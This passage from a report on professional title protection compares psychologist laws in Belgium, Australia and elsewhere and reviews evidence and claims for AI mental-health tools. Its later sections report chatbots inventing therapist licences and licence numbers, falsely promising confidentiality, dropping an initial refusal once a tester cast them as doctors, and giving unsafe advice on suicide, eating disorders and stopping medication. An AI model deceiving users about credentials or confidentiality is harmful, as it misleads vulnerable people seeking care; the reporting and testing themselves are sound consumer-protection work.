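Sentences have also become heavier. In June 2026 a fake podiatrist in Sydney received two years in jail, a record under the scheme, after pleading guilty to 16 breaches of the National Law. Hospital + Healthcare's *"Fake podiatrist" jailed after hundreds of consultations with vulnerable patients* (2026) reports that he carried out about 603 consultations over eighteen months, in patients' homes and at 14 aged care facilities. Presumably the facilities either had not checked the register or had not acted on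 what they found.

Suspended practitioners create a similar problem. According to Haggan (2026), in *Ahpra media warning after 'quite brazen' offending*, Ahpra also prosecuted a podiatrist who kept working and promoting himself for 18 months after his suspension, and it has urged media organisations to check the status of anyone who claims to be a registered practitioner. In June 2025 Ahpra issued its first public statement naming a suspended practitioner, using a power lawmakers added in 2023. A register entry does little for patients who already trust a practitioner and have no reason to check again, but a public warning may reach some of them.

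Ahpra cleared complaints about registered practitioners faster in 2025/26. It received 12,698 notifications, down from 13,327 the year before, and completed 13,171, the most in any year of the scheme (Haggan, 2026, *Ahpra celebrates 'early answers' over notifications*). These totals cover all professions and exclude offence complaints about impostors.

### Australia and Belgium compared

Belgium requires only the right diploma for the title of psychologist. Australia also requires a university qualification, plus supervised practice and, on some routes, an exam. An Australian client can therefore infer more from a newly registered psychologist's title than a Belgian client can. The difference is smaller for psychologists who treat patients, because Belgium has separate rules for clinical psychologists.

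The two countries differ more at renewal, when a Belgian psychologist only pays a yearly fee but an Australian one must also make the annual statement. An Australian registration is therefore better evidence that someone is fit to practise now, especially if they graduated decades ago.

Australia also goes further on advertising, which it regulates in the same statute that protects the title. If a registered psychologist there promises to cure anxiety in two weeks, the promise could be an offence under section 133. In Belgium, the main offence in the 1993 Act does not apply to a registered psychologist who makes the same promise, because the psychologist has a right to the title. A regulator would need to turn to the code of ethics or to other laws. Australian lawmakers evidently did not expect title protection to deal with exaggerated claims about treatment, so they wrote a separate rule.

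Australia can imprison offenders, whereas the Belgian Act of 1993 provided only for fines. Unlike Belgium, Australia sets the same maximum penalty for lapsed psychologists and people who never trained. Ahpra also brings its own prosecutions, while the Belgian Commission depends on the public prosecutor.

Belgium restricts who may practise psychotherapy, but in Australia unregistered people can practise it as long as they don't suggest that they are registered.

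## Does protecting a professional title protect the public?

Belgium and Australia both present their title laws as protection for clients. In theory, a protected title can help people a lot when they cannot judge a practitioner for themselves. The evidence that it does so in practice is more limited, partly because practitioners who lose a title can often keep practising under a different one.

### Why a trustworthy title can help

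In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how buyers' ignorance can ruin a market, using second-hand cars as his main example. Sellers know which cars are bad (the "lemons") and buyers don't, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average car on sale gets worse, buyers offer less, and more owners of better cars withdraw them from sale. Akerlof named licensing, along with guarantees and brand names, among the institutions that counteract this.

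An example with invented numbers shows how poor therapists might drive out good ones when clients can't judge quality. Suppose half the therapists in a town are good and half are poor. A course of treatment is worth €1,000 to a client if the therapist is good and €400 if not. Good therapists won't work for less than €800 a course, because they could earn that elsewhere, while poor ones will accept €300. If clients could tell them apart, both groups would find work. But a client who has to choose at random expects treatment worth €700 on average and won't pay more than that. The good therapists leave, clients realise who remains, and the price falls to €400 or less. Clients can no longer get the good treatment they would have paid for, although it was worth €200 more than it cost to provide.

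Now suppose the law reserves a title for therapists who pass a check that poor therapists fail. Training and fees add €100 to the cost of each course of treatment, so a good therapist must charge at least €900. Clients who understand the title will pay up to €1,000, so good therapists return to the market. Poor therapists can still practise without the title and charge up to €400, so clients who want cheaper help can still get it.

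This only works if few poor therapists get the title. If a share *q* of title holders are poor, treatment by a title holder is worth 1,000 − 600*q* euros on average, which falls below €900 once more than one holder in six is poor. Good therapists then leave again, despite the title. Poor therapists also have a reason to use the title falsely, since it lets them charge €900 instead of €400. The title's value therefore depends in part on the register, disciplinary action and prosecutions.

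Psychology fits the theory better than most trades. In *State Regulation of Psychologists*, a law review article on American legislation, Fischer (1980) reports the argument that people need more protection from bad psychologists than from bad barbers, because they find it harder to judge a psychologist's competence and may not recognise an injury. Lawsuits are unlikely to help, because a client would have to establish what duty the psychologist owed them, prove that the treatment caused the harm, and put a value on that harm.

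Later economists asked when the law should go further and shut out everyone below a minimum standard. Hayne Leland (1979) showed that a minimum standard can improve a market in which buyers can't see quality, especially where quality matters a lot to them and costs little to provide. He also argued that a profession allowed to write its own standard would probably set it too high. In Carl Shapiro's (1986) model, a licence is a compulsory minimum of training, which helps clients who value quality highly at the expense of those who would have preferred something cheaper. In the invented town, a law that banned the untitled therapists would deprive this second group of treatment that was worth €400 to them and cost only €300 to provide.

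Shapiro also found a drawback in certificates. Practitioners may train longer than their work requires, because the extra training is the only proof of quality clients can see.

### The case that titles protect the profession

The economist Milton Friedman (1962), among the best-known critics of occupational regulation, ranked registration, certification and licensing from the lightest control to the heaviest in *Capitalism and Freedom*. Like Washington's statute, he used "certification" for a title that the state reserves for people who have shown certain skills. His example was the American accountant. In most states anyone could practise accountancy, but only those who had passed a test could call themselves a certified public accountant. In his terms, Australia's psychology law and Belgium's Act of 1993 are forms of certification, although both countries call it registration, which for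 Friedman meant a list that anyone may join.

Friedman thought trades were likely to use all three to keep out competitors. Barbers care a great deal about the rules for barbers, while their customers spend little on haircuts and won't travel to the capital to testify. So the pressure for regulation comes from the trade, and members of the trade then run the board. He cited a survey by the lawyer Walter Gellhorn, which found that three-quarters of American licensing boards were made up entirely of licensed practitioners. *Economics of Occupational Licensing*, an older National Bureau of Economic Research study that drew on the licensed trades of Illinois in the 1950s, reported that complaints about unlicensed practice did not come from consumers.

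Belgium's history supports part of this. Psychologists and their would-be colleagues argued for years over who would get the title, and since 2025 only psychologists have voted for the assembly that runs the Commission. But a complaint from inside a profession isn't always self-serving. In the Australian case of the maths tutor, a registered psychologist exposed the false report, and the girl's mother benefited.

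Friedman called certification a "half-way house" and thought it much less harmful than licensing. If certified practitioners charge too much, clients can go to uncertified ones, which limits how far the title can raise prices. He also thought certification answered nearly every argument outsiders made for licensing. He argued that if people know too little to choose well, the state can inform them, and they should then be free to choose someone without a certificate. The main exception he allowed was harm to third parties, such as when an incompetent doctor causes an epidemic.

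This is a good argument for title protection over practice restriction, provided that clients notice the title and know what it means. Someone looking for help in a crisis may not, and Friedman offered little for that case. He also doubted that certification would last, because trades would press to turn it into licensing. Belgium did move from a title law to restrictions on clinical practice within about 23 years, but Australia has kept to title protection for psychologists since its national scheme began in 2010.

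### The profession's reply

At a 1950 symposium described by Fischer, psychologists said they wanted regulation mainly to protect the public, but admitted that they also wanted to protect themselves. They had reason to worry, because in 1948 a New York state senator had proposed that only licensed physicians be allowed to diagnose or treat mental disorders, which would have stopped most clinical psychologists from working. Psychologists helped defeat the proposal. The legislature later passed a bill to regulate psychologists, but Governor Dewey vetoed it in 1951, partly because medical organisations objected. New York enacted a law regulating them in 1956.

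Friedman mostly describes established trades shutting out newcomers. In New York, the psychologists were the newcomers, and a legal title helped secure their place against the doctors. A title law can therefore increase competition if an older profession would otherwise keep the whole field, though it still disadvantages the people it excludes.

One of those was Taylor, who had practiced in Illinois for nine years but had no advanced degree. When the state refused to certify him, he could no longer call himself a psychologist in the telephone book or on his office door. He said he lost his professional membership and some of his referrals and income. An Illinois court ruled in 1970 that the state could not reject him without some way to test his competence, and told it to examine him. His losses suggest that a title is worth money to the person who holds it, as both sides of the argument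 assume.

Another reply is that higher prices may be worth paying. Fischer cites the legal scholar Barron, who argued that licensing is justified if it costs clients less than the harm it prevents. This is the right comparison, but it requires measuring the harm. The South Dakota Legislature's *House Bill 1017* (2024), under which the state joined an agreement on psychologists' online practice across state borders, gives the usual official reason for licensing psychologists, which is to verify their education, training and experience and to ensure that they are accountable. A register can do both. Better treatment may follow, though the bill's stated purpose doesn't include it.

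Some opponents have complained that title laws protect too little, nearly the opposite of Friedman's complaint. In a 1960 Maryland case, challengers argued that the state's psychology law was arbitrary because it restricted only a few words and left incompetent people free to practise. The court upheld the law as a step towards protecting the public, and declined to judge whether the step was big enough.

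### What the studies measured

Economists can measure pay more easily than quality. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger (2013) surveyed American workers and found that those who needed a licence earned about 18% more than similar workers who did not. The difference for workers with a government certificate was much smaller. Friedman would have predicted this, since clients of a certified trade can still hire someone without a certificate. But the survey compared different people at one time, so some of the 18% may reflect ability that the researchers couldn't observe. Pfeffer (1974), which Fischer cites, found no evidence that licensing by itself affected income.

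Most of the research on quality also concerns licensing, and it gives little support for stricter rules. A 2015 White House report reviewed twelve studies and found that stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only two of them. But researchers measured what they could count, and those measures may miss the rare disasters that licensing is meant to prevent.

Title protection depends on clients paying attention to the credential. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) tested this on a large online platform where Americans hire people for home improvements. The platform checked professionals' licences and displayed the result, and the researchers used differences in when a licence appeared to estimate its effect on customers' choices. Customers responded more to a professional's reviews than to the verified licence. A separate survey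 of consumers outside the platform had similar results. The researchers also found that states with stricter licensing rules had less competition and higher prices, but no higher demand or customer satisfaction.

There was some evidence that customers treated licences and reviews as substitutes, so a licence may matter more for someone with few reviews. A homeowner can see whether the tap still drips and write an honest review, but a client who feels better after ten sessions can't know whether the sessions were the cause. In Australia, the advertising rules also forbid testimonials, so a psychologist's title faces little of the competition from reviews that licences faced on the platform. The title therefore probably gets more attention than a plumber's licence. The study is still a reason for caution, because its customers had the official information on the screen, whereas a psychologist's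 client usually has to look for it.

We learn little from studies like these about how competent title holders are. In one American case, Whittle, a consultant who had advised businesses on psychology since the early 1950s, took Oklahoma's board to court after it refused him a licence. The board then asked three experts from other states to observe his work. They judged him only marginally qualified but did not recommend refusal, because they knew of less competent people practising psychology in their own or other states. The board let him continue working but withheld the licence. The psychologist Carl Rogers had gone further in 1973, when he complained that there were as many certified charlatans as uncertified ones. He was giving an impression and had not counted them, but checking degrees at the start of people's careers could hardly have shown that he was wrong.

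Entry rules can also harm the public by reducing the supply of care, a harm that complaint figures don't measure. The Texas Sunset Commission, which reviews state agencies, recommended dropping several unnecessary barriers to becoming a psychologist, to ease a shortage of mental health workers. Unlike Friedman, it wanted to keep the licence but make it easier to get. Australia's review of its training route has a similar aim.

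### Florida without a psychologist law

Florida accidentally stopped protecting the title of psychologist. The Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2020) explains that in 1976 the state adopted "sunset" reviews, under which laws regulating occupations would expire unless the legislature renewed them. The committees had to ask whether the public would suffer significant harm without the regulation, whether a less restrictive method would do, and whether the extra cost was worse than the harm. The psychology law expired on 1 July 1979, and South Dakota's law lapsed too.

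Time's *Mind-bending fray in Florida* reported that counties then issued local licences to anyone who applied. A reporter who had failed psychology at college became a licensed psychologist in Miami, a hamster became an "animal psychologist" in Pensacola, and Polk County licensed a pet chameleon as a psychoanalyst and sex therapist.

These licences were registration in Friedman's sense, since the counties turned nobody away. They were arguably worse than no licence, because a client who saw one on the wall might think that someone had checked the holder's qualifications. People go on trusting a title for a while after the state stops protecting it, and newcomers can use that trust. However, the stories don't show that clients received worse treatment in those months. The reporter did not intend to treat anybody, and trained psychologists were as qualified as before.

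The sources also disagree on why the law lapsed. Time blamed a legislature rushing to adjourn. Fischer, relying on the newspaper of the American Psychological Association, wrote that the legislatures of both states refused to renew their laws largely because psychologists could not agree on proper standards, particularly whether counsellors should qualify. If Fischer was right, clients lost their protection because of a dispute over who should hold the title. A similar dispute delayed protection for clients in Belgium.

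Florida soon reversed course. Its present psychology law dates back to an act of 1981, according to the Florida Senate's text. Under the Florida Code's *Violations; penalties; injunction* (1997), people without a licence or an exemption could not describe themselves with any form of "psychologist", "psychology", "psychological" or "psychodiagnostic", and could not describe any test or report as psychological. A separate clause covered "psychotherapy". The rule on tests and reports is unusual because it controls how a product is described, as well as a person.

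The sunset reviews didn't reduce regulation overall. Florida completed 240 of them between 1977 and 1991, and in that time repealed an estimated 20 regulatory laws and created 50. The first review of a programme was more useful than later ones, and all of them took a lot of staff time, so the state ended the process in 1991. The survival of the other laws doesn't prove that they worked, and Friedman would have attributed it to the trades defending them.

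### Moving to an unprotected word

Florida made its list long because the most common way around a title law is to use a different word. France has the clearest example. Until its reforms of 2004 to 2010, anyone there could set up as a *psychothérapeute*. The new rules reserved the title for people with at least 400 hours of training in psychopathology and a practical placement, with exemptions for some existing professions. Title holders also had to enter their names on a public list in their area.

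According to Rouquet (2011), in *De la nécessité de protéger l'exercice de la psychothérapie*, people who couldn't meet the conditions for using the title *psychothérapeute* replaced it on their door plates with *psychothérapie*, the name of the activity, sometimes adding *psychopraticien* ("psycho-practitioner"). This was legal because the law protected the title and not the practice. They also persuaded the French Yellow Pages to add a heading for psychotherapy "outside the regulated framework", after the heading for psychotherapists. Rouquet chairs a campaign group against abusive therapies and gives no source for his figure of "thousands" of such practitioners, but a commercial directory would be unlikely to add a heading for only a handful of people.

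The changed plates are good evidence of what title protection does. Practitioners with no right to the title stopped using it, at least on their plates, and clients could check the rest against a list. Whether clients were better off depends on whether they saw a difference between the two headings. If they did, title protection had split the market into checked and unchecked practitioners, as Friedman wanted, and the new heading was fairly candid. If they read *psychothérapie* and *psychothérapeute* as the same thing, they still could not tell good therapists from poor ones. Finding out would have meant following the practitioners who changed their plates and counting the clients who stayed with them, but Rouquet gives no such count.

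He proposed a general law under which every protected title would also protect the work that goes with it. He gave the example of a court that orders an offender to undergo psychotherapy and then has to explain which kind it means. A general law would settle that, but it would have to define each activity, which is the problem that led Senator Gijs to protect only a title in Belgium in 1984. It would also turn every title law into a licensing law, with the higher prices and reduced choice that the economists warned about.

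Belgium has since restricted psychotherapy, so newcomers there can't use the French solution. They can still call themselves coaches, a title for which the law sets no training requirements. In 2025 the Commission des Psychologues advised against recognising coaching as a profession. Recognition would presumably have given the title some official standing without requiring a psychologist's diploma. But the Commission may have been defending its members against a rival, and even a bare list of coaches might help clients find out who they were dealing with. The Commission's annual report does not estimate how many clients choose a coach because they believe coaches are trained similarly to psychologists.

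In the United Kingdom, people could avoid the rule and still call themselves psychologists. When the country brought psychologists under statutory regulation in 2009, it reserved "practitioner psychologist", "registered psychologist" and seven specialist titles, including "clinical psychologist" and "forensic psychologist". It left "psychologist" on its own unprotected, which spared university researchers who never treat anyone from having to register. This was the reverse of the Belgian amendment of 1986. Under the British scheme, a person with no training could call themselves a "child psychologist" because that title was not reserved, and a parent would not notice unless they knew which titles were.

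## What do AI mental-health and assessment tools claim, and how much of it is shown?

In the best-documented cases of chatbots claiming to hold a licence, an AI model generated the false details during a conversation, often after a user had set up a character as a doctor or therapist. Companies make most of the claims that evidence supports a tool, and they tend to cite research on a method, such as cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), much more often than research on the product itself. At least one generative chatbot has done well in a randomised trial, but that trial provides little evidence about other products.

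### False licences

In June 2026 the news organisation Spotlight PA published a test of ten popular companion and role-play sites. Its reporter chose a ready-made character or, where necessary, wrote a description to create a doctor, then listed invented symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. According to White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, characters on five of the sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave false licence numbers when asked. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed in the same circumstances.

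The claims came from the chatbots' replies, not from the companies' advertising. Talkie already had a "Dr. Jenna" with more than 1,300 followers, but the model added the five years in practice and the licence number "12345". On Replika, the reporter had to create the character. At first it declined to give medical advice and recommended a health care provider, but after the reporter told the character it was a doctor, it supplied a licence number on request.

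Kindroid told Spotlight PA that its model produces "plausible-sounding output that matches the role", and that it would invent a case citation in the same way. This fairly describes how language models work, but it doesn't show that false licence numbers are unavoidable, since three of the best-known chatbots didn't give any. The test also doesn't show how often chatbots give false numbers in ordinary use, where few people may ask a character for its licence number.

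The model can invent credentials much more convincing than "12345". A character on Meta's AI Studio, which lets people build chatbots for Instagram, claimed to be a licensed psychologist with a doctorate, board certification and more than ten years' experience. It gave the number LP94372 and offered to guide the user through checking it with the psychology boards. 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* reports similar conversations with characters made by other users and by the reporter. Anyone who checked the number would have found that it was false, but the offer to help may have made checking seem unnecessary, much as the false registration number did in the Australian case of the maths tutor.

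Character.AI, the role-play site in the parents' lawsuits, also lets users create characters. *Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?* describes one that claimed to be a licensed counsellor who had worked in therapy since 1999. A small notice at the bottom told users to treat everything it said as fiction. Pennsylvania has sued the company over a user-made character called "Emilie". According to McDermott's *Character flaw*, Emilie claimed to be a licensed doctor of psychiatry and gave an investigator an invalid licence number.

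The American Psychological Association asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate Character.AI and other chatbot makers for deceptive practices, as Dupré reports in *American Psychological Association Urges FTC to Investigate AI Chatbots*. In February 2025 its chief executive, Arthur Evans, cited lawsuits over two teenagers to an FTC panel. One of them, a 14-year-old boy, died by suicide after talking with a character that claimed to be a licensed psychologist, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Psychologists sound alarm over AI ‘therapists’*. In such cases, whoever created the character probably chose the label "psychologist", but the claim to hold a licence could have come from the creator's description or from the model.

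Evans objected to the chatbots' design as well as their use of the title. According to The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), the association warned that chatbots "masquerading" as therapists could drive vulnerable people to harm themselves or others, because their makers had programmed them to reinforce a user's thinking rather than challenge it.

In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America sent a complaint signed by many other groups, *Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), to the FTC and to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of every state. The complaint describes fabricated licence numbers and false promises of confidentiality on both Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio.

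Hengesbach and Winters (2026), in *No license required*, tested five of the most-used "therapist" or "psychiatrist" characters on Character.AI. All five claimed that the conversation was confidential, although the company's policies allow it to collect chats and share user data with third parties. People are more likely to believe this false promise from a "therapist", because human therapists usually owe their clients secrecy. The company's rules forbid characters that give medical advice, yet the researchers easily found such characters. A user may have written a character's description and a model its replies, but the company hosts the character and could remove it.

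Companies write some identity claims themselves, usually about human staff. Madrid Cagigal, Citil Akyol and colleagues (2026), in *Digital mental health apps for young people in Europe*, examined app-store descriptions of 171 apps in seven countries. Sixteen of the apps connected users with therapists. Five of these descriptions promised clinical psychologists and six promised certified or qualified psychologists. The researchers worked only from the descriptions, so they could not verify the therapists' credentials, though the claims may well be true.

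### Evidence claims in app stores

*Using science to sell apps* (Larsen, Huckvale and colleagues, 2019) examined the store descriptions of 73 high-ranking mental health apps. Of these apps, 47 claimed to diagnose a condition or to improve symptoms, mood or self-management. Scientific language was the most common support for such claims, and 24 apps named a specific technique. Only two descriptions reported results from the app itself, one from a pilot study and one from users' reports of feeling better. One app cited published research, but that research validated a questionnaire, not the app.

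The researchers also searched the literature for each technique and the condition it was supposed to help. They found good support for 26 of 49 combinations, including CBT for depression, unclear evidence for 13 and none for ten. Several apps offered "binaural beats", in which each ear hears a slightly different tone, for depression or anxiety, and the researchers found no evidence that these helped. In a separate review, Marshall, Dunstan and Bartik (2019), in *The Digital Psychiatrist*, found research behind the claims of only 3.41% of apps that offered to treat depression or anxiety. The apps' developers had done most of that research.

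AI apps also often use validated techniques without having been tested as products. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Mobile Phone Apps for Child Mental Health* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 AI apps open to users under 18. Twenty used clinically validated techniques, but only two had been through clinical trials. *Perinatal mental health apps* (Chang, 2026) reports that a 2026 review of 38 apps for mental health during and after pregnancy found peer-reviewed evidence for three.

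An advertiser can therefore mention CBT truthfully and still mislead people about the app. Much of the research on CBT concerns treatment by trained therapists, and Larsen and colleagues caution that an app said to deliver CBT may contain little of it. Yang and colleagues found that nearly all the apps described their features accurately, but a buyer can't know from an accurate description whether the features help.

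Some companies claim more than this. KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist* found about 45 AI therapy apps in Apple's App Store in March 2026. One claimed that researchers had proved it effective and that it relieved anxiety and stress 2.3 times faster, without saying faster than what. Nobody can check that number without knowing the comparison, even though it sounds more scientific than "fast relief".

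Lyra Health called its AI chatbot "clinical-grade" in October 2025, citing more than a decade of experience, "proven clinical outcomes", the training of its providers and strict safety protocols. Lyra was just introducing the chatbot, so the earlier outcomes must have come from its other services. They may be a good reason to trust the company, but they are not evidence that the chatbot works. The Verge called the phrase "marketing puffery". In American advertising law, puffery is praise too vague to prove false, such as "the world's best coffee".

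When people ask AI models for advice, the replies also include claims about the evidence for other treatments. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, gave 41 models descriptions of 19 cases, each written as if by a clinician, a relative or the person concerned. They asked first for general recommendations, then for ones about medication, therapy, procedures and apps, and collected 35,055 replies. They also had 29 of the models rate lists of possible treatments for the same cases.

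The models mostly recommended treatments that they also rated well. But when a question was about a single type of treatment, their first choice was more often one they had rated below zero, usually with conditions attached. So a user who asks "Are there any apps you would recommend?" could get a weaker suggestion than one who asks what would help. Many of the models also advised clinicians somewhat as a colleague would, and gave patients and relatives simpler, more cautious replies.

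### The Therabot trial

Therabot, a generative AI chatbot from Dartmouth College in the United States, has some of the best evidence. For *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned participants to Therabot or a waiting list. The Therabot group improved more in all three areas.

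Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users of the chatbot, Therabot, who had depression. This figure compares people before and after treatment, so it probably overstates Therabot's effect, because people often seek help when they feel worst and then improve somewhat without treatment. The effect of being offered Therabot is the difference in improvement between its users and the people on the waiting list.

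Even that difference may not come from the therapy techniques. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, while Therabot's users received daily prompts and a place to write about their feelings. A stricter trial would have compared Therabot with another activity that took similar time and attention. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps*, an assessment by an American non-profit that rates media for families, cites a test in which users of ELIZA, a decades-old chatbot without modern AI, improved more than users of a purpose-built AI chatbot. If ELIZA can do that, a good result against a waiting list doesn't show that the AI model matters.

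The trial also excluded people in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis, according to the registration in Veeva's *Chatbot for depression, anxiety and eating disorders*. This was sensible, since nobody knew how the chatbot would affect them. But some people in these groups will use an app on general sale unless its maker screens them out. The trial therefore doesn't show that Therabot is safe for everyone who downloads it.

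The Therabot trial is even weaker evidence for other companies' products. The Dartmouth researchers trained Therabot on a dataset built from current best practice in therapy and psychology. They wrote that existing companion chatbots "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms", as quoted in Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). The trial shows that a generative chatbot can help some people, which is a good reason to test more of them, but it cannot show that a chatbot with different training and safeguards will help.

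Much of the older evidence has a similar problem. According to *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, earlier reviews found promising effects, but most of the chatbots they covered chose their replies from a prepared set. A clinician can read every reply such a program might give before anyone uses it. Generative chatbots write new replies, so they may handle unexpected remarks better but may also say something harmful that nobody foresaw.

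Common Sense Media cites a 2025 meta-analysis that pooled 15 randomised trials in adults. Only the improvement in depression was statistically significant. Most treatments lasted eight weeks or less, and only five trials reported any later follow-up. The evidence for adolescents is thinner. The largest study of young people tested a school app called Alongside. Distress had fallen after one month, but after three months it had fallen only among students who were more distressed at the start. The results for depression, anxiety and loneliness were mostly null. An advertisement telling teenagers that an app is "proven to reduce anxiety" would go well beyond this evidence.

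### How the tools handle emergencies

A product can have published research behind it and still respond badly to someone in danger. Between January and April 2026, researchers from Common Sense Media and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab tested five mental health apps while posing as users aged 8 to 15. They held more than 3,100 exchanges on subjects from school stress to suicidal thoughts, and psychiatrists reviewed the transcripts.

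The consumer app Wysa has more than six million users and dozens of peer-reviewed publications. When a tester expressed suicidal intent, the app offered several options, including "You misunderstood". If the tester chose that, the app changed the subject without checking further. It also lost a safety plan that a tester had made earlier the same day. When a tester showed a series of signs of an eating disorder, it congratulated them on losing weight.

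These results don't show how often Wysa fails real users. The researchers used one account for most of the apps and did not track anyone's health. The assessment also excluded Wysa's separate product for schools and health services. But Wysa's terms allow users from the age of 13, so it was fair to test the app for teenage use. A trial that measures average improvement in adults would probably not reveal these faults, so a claim that an app is "safe" needs its own tests.

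The school apps did better, mainly because people were involved. On Sonar, staff write to the students and the AI only suggests replies. When the researchers simulated crises on Sonar and Alongside, a staff member called the test account's guardian within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. But Alongside's software marked at least one mention of suicidal thoughts as "Risk Level: None".

A chatbot's advice can also become less safe as a conversation goes on. At first, the Character.AI characters that Hengesbach and Winters tested discouraged the user from suddenly stopping medication. Later, two of them supported coming off antidepressants under the chatbot's supervision and gave the user a personalised plan for it. One encouraged the user to put its advice before the doctor's. A company that tested only the first few replies could honestly report that its chatbot had passed.

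In another study, trained peer counsellors held practice sessions with versions of OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama that had been instructed to act as a CBT counsellor or to use a related therapy. Three licensed psychologists reviewed the replies and identified 15 kinds of risk, including poor handling of suicidal thoughts, according to OrthoAtlanta's *AI Therapist?*. An app maker who gives a general model similar instructions could advertise "CBT-based support", which would be accurate but incomplete.

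### Claims to detect depression or emotion

Some apps also claim to detect how users feel. Madrid Cagigal and colleagues found 28 AI chatbots among their 171 apps, and the main claims in the chatbots' descriptions included detecting emotional states or stress levels. The researchers did not test whether the apps could do this. In Larsen and colleagues' older sample, seven apps claimed to diagnose or detect a condition, and five supported the claim with scientific language.

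To support a claim that its tool detects depression, a company would need to compare the tool's results with those of a careful clinical interview, in people like those who will use it. An accuracy figure can mislead even when it is true. Suppose a tool correctly identifies 90% of people with depression and correctly clears 90% of everyone else, so its seller could advertise it as "90% accurate" to any customer. If an employer uses it on 1,000 staff, 50 of whom have depression, it will flag 45 of them and 95 of the other 950, so about two in three of the people it flags are not depressed. In a clinic where 500 of 1,000 patients have depression, it would flag 450 of them and 50 of the others, so nine in ten of the people it flags would have depression.

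Personality scores are harder to check, since no interview settles how conscientious somebody is. The seller has to show that the score agrees with established tests or predicts something the buyer cares about, such as performance in a particular job.

Research on a validated questionnaire supports only the questionnaire score, not anything else a tool infers. An app might include the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, and also infer the user's mood from chat messages. Those inferences need their own tests, because mistakes can put people at risk. A school counsellor who relied on Alongside's mistaken risk level, for example, might have overlooked a student in crisis.

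### Signs of outside approval

None of the 73 app descriptions that Larsen and colleagues read in 2019 mentioned certification or accreditation. The researchers thought this might mean that developers of popular apps saw no need for it. Developers can mention other official-sounding facts. For example, Wysa received a "Breakthrough Device" designation from the FDA for its work with adults who have chronic pain and depression. The FDA gives this status to speed up the development and review of promising devices before it decides whether to authorise them. The designation is neither an approval nor evidence about teenagers. According to Public Citizen (2026), the FDA had not approved any AI psychotherapy chatbot by early February 2026.

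A parent could easily misread an app store's age rating as a judgment that a chatbot is safe for a child. Madrid Cagigal and colleagues point out that these ratings reflect the stores' thresholds for content and don't show that an app suits children. KFF Health News found that 15 of roughly 45 therapy apps were listed as suitable for four-year-olds. Youper, which Common Sense Media tested, was designed for adults but rated 9+.

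### What users take from the words

Developers evidently think the word "therapy" attracts users. The founder of OhSofia! AI Therapy Chat, an app with six-figure downloads, explained the name to KFF Health News by saying that people "are looking for therapy". The app's privacy policy warns that the app does not diagnose or treat users and is no substitute for professional care. Executives told the outlet that this wasn't confusing, because the apps contain disclaimers.

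In the Spotlight PA report, Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, doubted that disclaimers get through to users, many of whom ask AI about their symptoms much as they would use a search engine. Her doubt is plausible, especially when developers put the promise in the app's name and the warning in its privacy policy. Common Sense Media suggests that teenagers who believe an expert designed their app may be less likely to look for other help.

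These arguments are reasonable, but they don't measure what users believe. In a KFF poll, nearly 60% of adults who had used a chatbot for mental health did not follow up with a professional. Some may have trusted the chatbot too much, while others may have felt better or been unable to afford a therapist. Therabot's users reported that they could trust it about as much as a mental health professional, but they had used it in a trial, not judged it from an advertisement. A better test would show people the same app with and without "clinically validated" in its description, then ask who they thought had checked it and whether they would still see a therapist.

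## Which laws stop an AI system from passing as a licensed professional?

California has the clearest rule. Since 1 January 2026, its licensing boards have been able to act against a company whose AI system uses a reserved health title or implies that a licensed human is answering. The older psychologist laws of Belgium and Australia may also apply to some chatbots, but their drafters had human impostors in mind. Several other American states restrict AI therapy itself, and Pennsylvania has asked a court to apply an ordinary medical licensing law to a chatbot company.

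Two invented companies show how much the wording matters. One sells an app called "Anna, your online psychologist", in which software writes every reply. The other sells a companion chatbot and never mentions psychology in its advertising, but the chatbot tells one user that it is a registered psychologist.

### Belgium's and Australia's offences

The false psychologists Ahpra has taken to court were people, and Belgium's Act of 1993 also assumes a human offender. Whether the offences cover a chatbot therefore has to be judged from their wording.

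Article 9 of the Belgian Act, which applies to people without the diploma, covers misleading signs as well as the title. The Belgian Commission of Psychologists interprets "sign" broadly. Its *When is there a case of title abuse?* lists abbreviations such as "psy", job titles, web addresses and any number that looks like a registration number. Anna's name is clearly the kind of sign the Commission objects to, and so is a registration number that the companion chatbot makes up.

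Identifying the offender is harder. Software has no diploma, but it can't pay a fine or acquire a criminal record, so a prosecutor would have to charge the company or its managers. Anna's maker could reply that it never claimed to be a psychologist and only named a product. A court that read Article 9 strictly might accept this, but one that considered the law's purpose might not, because Anna's clients, like an impostor's, trust an unqualified adviser.

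The offence of helping an impostor doesn't solve the problem. According to the Belgian Commission of Psychologists' *What is "title abuse"?*, it covers anyone who intentionally helps, encourages or allows another person to assume the title. That would apply to a website that knowingly advertises human impostors. But there is no other person when a chatbot assumes the title, and the companion company did not intend its software to make the claim.

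The Belgian Commission of Psychologists has already dealt with a related case, involving AI-generated "fake psychologists" in a magazine. In *Opinions and Reactions of the Commission of Psychologists*, it announced that it would question the publisher to find out whether the title had been misused or a colleague had written the article under a false identity. It would also complain to the Journalism Ethics Council. The Commission evidently thought that an invented psychologist might break the title law and that the publisher should answer for it, but it did not treat the point as settled. The complaint to a press council also suggests that it did not want to rely on the criminal offence alone.

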